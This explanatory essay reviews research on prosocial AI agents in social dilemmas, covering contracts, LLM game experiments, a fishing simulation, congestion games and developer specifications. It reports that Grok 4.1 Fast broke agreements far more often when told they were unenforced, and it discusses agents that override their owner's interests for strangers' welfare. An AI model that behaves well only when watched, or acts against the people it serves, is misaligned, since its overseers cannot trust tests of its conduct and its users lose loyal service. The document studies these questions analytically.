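Huang and colleagues offer two more concrete conditions under which their assumption holds. One is that the service cannot prove that anyone defected. If an assistant holds its extra tables under invented names and the records look the same as if it had been restrained, it pays the same fee either way and still gains 0.8. The other is a limit on penalties. If the service can charge at most 0.5, an aggressive assistant still gains 0.3. Both conditions seem likely in open systems, where new names are easy to create and nobody has much power to punish. The theorem is best read as applying to such cases, and Huang and colleagues accept that it fails if contracts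 can cover everything or if penalties are unlimited.

They also discuss an objection that the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised in 1999. If the parties can predict their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, they can write a contract in terms of payoffs, and it may not matter that they can't describe the situations that would produce those payoffs. Other economists doubt that real parties can predict their payoffs or commit not to renegotiate.

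Prosocial agents close the gap because they give weight to total welfare even in situations the contract doesn't cover. If λ is high enough, an agent that abandons the best outcome loses more through the fall in the total than it gains for itself, so the best outcome becomes an equilibrium, provided the agents have enough information to recognise it. Huang and colleagues add that prosociality benefits every individual in a strict social dilemma, in the sense that each party does better if all cooperate than if all defect (2 against 1 in the booking example). But an owner who is the only one to choose a prosocial assistant gets 0.2.

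### Hidden effort

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues had five language models play 27,000 single-round games. Some were prisoner's dilemmas. Others were stag hunts, in which cooperation pays best if the other side cooperates too but worst if it does not. In the harder version of each game, a player also chose between high and low effort, and contracts could not refer to effort. These payoffs, which fit their formula, are for two players who both cooperate:

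| | Other: high effort | Other: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **Low effort** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

A contract can make both players cooperate, but each would still gain 2 by slacking while the other worked hard.

The researchers told some models to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the total, and gave a third group neither instruction. The models could negotiate a contract, which in one condition a separate program enforced. In the prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, pairs reached the highest possible total in these percentages of games:

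| Contract | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
| Enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

When effort was not an issue, the difference between selfish and prosocial pairs under enforced contracts shrank from about 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. This fits the theory that contracts fail when they cannot enforce some of the relevant behavior, such as effort.

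However, the figures exaggerate the loss, because any outcome below the highest total counts as a failure. In the payoffs above, if one player works and the other slacks, their total is 19 instead of 20, but this is scored the same as the 12 they get if both slack. Measured by payoffs, selfish pairs with enforced contracts got 63% of what prosocial pairs got without contracts, and 87% in the stag hunt.

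The result in the last column is also unsurprising, since the models had the payoffs in front of them and instructions to maximise the total, so they mainly had to read a table correctly. The middle column, for models given neither instruction, is more interesting. Without a contract, these models behaved almost as selfishly as those told to be selfish. Huang and colleagues estimated λ to be near zero for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast, and at least 4.1 for the much older GPT-4o. Yet with an agreement that nobody would enforce, the group without instructions reached 89%. This may be obedience more than concern for the other side, since the prompt they published for such a game told the model to "honor your commitment and follow the agreed terms".

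### Five agents and a lake

In the second experiment, five agents fished for up to twelve months in a lake that held 100 tonnes of fish. The fish they left each month doubled by the next, up to 100 tonnes, so each agent could safely take 10 tonnes a month and the group could catch 600 tonnes in a year. In another version, the growth rate varied at random. Huang and colleagues ran 900 simulations, varying the number of prosocial agents from zero to five.

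Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tonnes on average and made the lake last four months longer. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by only about 30 tonnes. Enforced contracts lowered it by 28 tonnes when growth was predictable and made no clear difference when growth was random.

The poor result for enforced contracts is only weak evidence against the theorem, because the models wrote bad contracts. When growth is predictable, a perfect contract is easy to write, since it only has to give each agent 10 tonnes. One GPT-4o group instead limited everyone to 1.5 tonnes a month until the lake recovered to 75. Groups renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was demonstrably wasteful. Help with writing better contracts might have benefited these agents as much as giving them concern for each other's welfare.

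Prosocial agents fared badly when grouped with selfish ones. Huang and colleagues report that a single selfish agent could cause the lake to collapse, and that it gained relative to the others when no other agent was selfish. If the other four take 10 tonnes each in the first month, the selfish agent can take the remaining 60. That is six times what each of the others caught, but only half of the 120 tonnes it would have caught by taking 10 tonnes a month all year. A selfish agent that planned better, and knew which month was the last, would wait until then to take more than its share.

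### Who would choose a prosocial agent?

Exploitation is milder in the booking example. If nine assistants have a λ of 0.8 and the tenth is self-interested, the owners of the nine still do better than if every assistant were aggressive. But each of those owners would gain by switching to a self-interested assistant, so prosocial assistants will become rare if owners copy whoever earns more, as collective assistants did in Willis and colleagues' large groups.

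An agent can protect itself by giving weight to other parties' welfare only on certain conditions, such as that they do the same. Hogg and Jennings's most successful agents did something similar by learning which neighbours lent bulldozers and asking those first. This works between two parties, but an assistant on a shared booking page cannot be considerate to eight diners while excluding the ninth.

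Owners may also never choose how considerate their agents are. Most BitTorrent users kept a program that uploaded more than it had to, and most owners of assistants will probably keep whatever disposition the developer supplies. A developer with many users on the same services has a selfish reason to make its assistant considerate, but rivals could then advertise one that gets better restaurant tables.

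### Loyalty to the owner

If an estate agent accepted a low offer because the buyer needed the house more than the seller needed the money, most sellers would call it a betrayal. It would also generally breach the legal duty of loyalty that human agents owe their clients, which requires them to act for the client's benefit in everything the job covers unless the client consents otherwise. Software is not a legal agent in this sense, but users may reasonably expect the same loyalty from an assistant that a company markets as working for them.

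A prosocial weight threatens an agent's loyalty less than one might think when the two sides are only negotiating a price. Each extra pound for the seller is a pound less for the buyer, so the total does not change, and an agent with a λ of 0.8 will still try to get the best price. The only difference is that it will be a little more careful not to lose a sale that benefits both sides.

The conflict arises when something is worth more to a stranger than to its owner. In Rasmusson and Janson's example, a traveller has a room in a full hotel. An assistant with a λ of 0.8 would give the room to anyone who would gain at least 2.25 times what the traveller lost. Few travellers would want this. It also invites fraud, because a stranger's agent can falsely claim that the stranger is desperate.

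One reply is that the duty allows for consent, so a developer could tell owners about the weight and let them change it. Another is that loyalty has always had limits. A lawyer has to argue the client's case but may not forge evidence for it. On this model, an assistant would keep the hotel room, which its owner obtained fairly, but would decline to hold four restaurant tables at once. This seems the better design for most purposes, and an owner could hardly call it disloyal. However, it replaces the weight on total welfare with limits on how the agent may pursue its owner's interests, and somebody has to decide what those limits are.

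### When altruism makes congestion worse

Agents that try to help everyone can also get stuck in a bad arrangement that selfish agents would leave. Suppose there are two servers and two assistants, each with one job to run. A server takes one second to run a job alone, or two seconds per job if it has two. Each assistant is close to a different server, and using the distant one adds 1.5 seconds. Each happens to be using its distant server, so each job takes 2.5 seconds.

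If one assistant moves its job to the nearby server, the two jobs share that server. The job that moved now takes 2 seconds and the other takes 3.5. A selfish assistant will move, because this cuts its own job from 2.5 seconds to 2. The other will then move as well, and both jobs will take 1 second. But an assistant that wants to minimise the total time will stay, because moving alone would raise the total from 5 seconds to 5.5. Moving saves its owner half a second and adds the same amount to the total, so with any λ above 1, neither assistant moves and both jobs still take 2.5 seconds.

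Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Ioannis Caragiannis and others showed in 2010 that a similar kind of altruism can be harmful in games of this type, where each user adds noticeably to the delay. For linear delays, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives an upper limit on the price of anarchy of

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α),

where α is the degree of altruism. The limit is 5/2 when everyone is selfish and rises to 3 when everyone cares only about the total.

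A mixture of altruists and selfish users can make congestion worse than complete selfishness would, even when each user is a negligible part of the traffic. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. In the worst cases, altruists do the most harm when they make up exactly half of the traffic, and the harm disappears as their share approaches none or all. The harm is also greater when delays rise more steeply with traffic. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for conditions that guarantee that altruists reduce congestion on such networks.

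Huang and colleagues reply that congestion games are not social dilemmas, because no action is always the cooperative one; the best server depends on which servers the others choose. This is a fair defence of their theorem, and in the booking example a prosocial weight cannot backfire in this way, since restraint always adds 1 to the total. But an assistant in an open system will meet both kinds of problem and may not know which it is facing. In the two-server example, the assistants need to coordinate, and a short message would help them more than a higher λ.

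Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, go further and doubt that improving individual agents is the right approach. They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when competing reservation systems make phantom bookings, restaurants' software overbooks in response, and "fully booked" restaurants have empty tables. They write that a system can be "perfectly aligned with its specification, values included, and still make ...". An assistant that learned how restaurants behaved last year may misjudge what helps people this year, because restaurants have since adapted to assistants. Trivedi and colleagues want developers to test agents among others that adapt, and to treat institutions as part of the design. This is compatible with the prosocial agents Huang and colleagues call for, but it suggests that such agents are not enough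 on their own.

### Certifying an agent's disposition

Many problems with exploitation would disappear if agents could recognise one another's dispositions. In Ao and Wu's model, an AI that could not defect survived once people could see who had one and refuse to deal with anyone who did not. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code for a prosocial instruction before working together.

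A language model is harder to inspect than a short program. Nobody can yet reliably read a large model's disposition from its weights, and companies keep the weights of their best models secret. A prompt is easy to read, but its owner can change it after the inspection. The company that runs the model could confirm which prompt is in use, but counterparties would then have to trust the company.

Instructing an agent to be considerate also does not guarantee that it will be, so a certifier would want to test the agent as well. But an agent may behave well only because it expects consequences. In a small test by Huang and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast broke the same agreement 4% of the time when told that it would be enforced and 27% of the time when told that it would not.

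Perrault and Wilder propose experiments that could help to separate real concern for others from calculation. A tester can hide the agent's choices from future partners, and can also pair the agent with a copy whose rewards conflict with its own. An agent that helps copies only because they share its goals should then stop helping. But a few sentences in the prompt can change how current models behave, so certifying an agent in one setting would be weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

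### What developers ask of their models

The two largest American developers of personal agents and models have published rules on how far a model should consider people other than its user, and neither uses anything like a fixed λ. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should follow a chain of command made up of the company's rules, developers' instructions and users' instructions. OpenAI argues that if models obeyed only instructions that seemed good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This position rules out an agent that maximises *V* with a large λ.

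In OpenAI's *Model Spec*, other people's welfare is mainly a limit on what users can ask for. The October 2025 version aims to prevent "serious harm to users or others". In October 2026, the company reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists "faithfulness to human intent" first and harm minimisation second. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, and another value, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

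Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side of a negotiation without representing its interests, and courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return. This is close to a lawyer's loyalty to a client, and less generous than Claude Fable 5.1 was toward most other models in Perrault and Wilder's experiment.

Both companies would presumably want an assistant to refuse to crash a restaurant's website. It is harder to say whether they would want it to refuse to hold four tables while a diner decides. Holding the tables is bad manners, which OpenAI's value of care seems to cover, but each of the nine other diners loses only 0.2, which is not serious harm. If the diner explicitly asks for it, the assistant has to weigh its user's instruction against small losses to many strangers.
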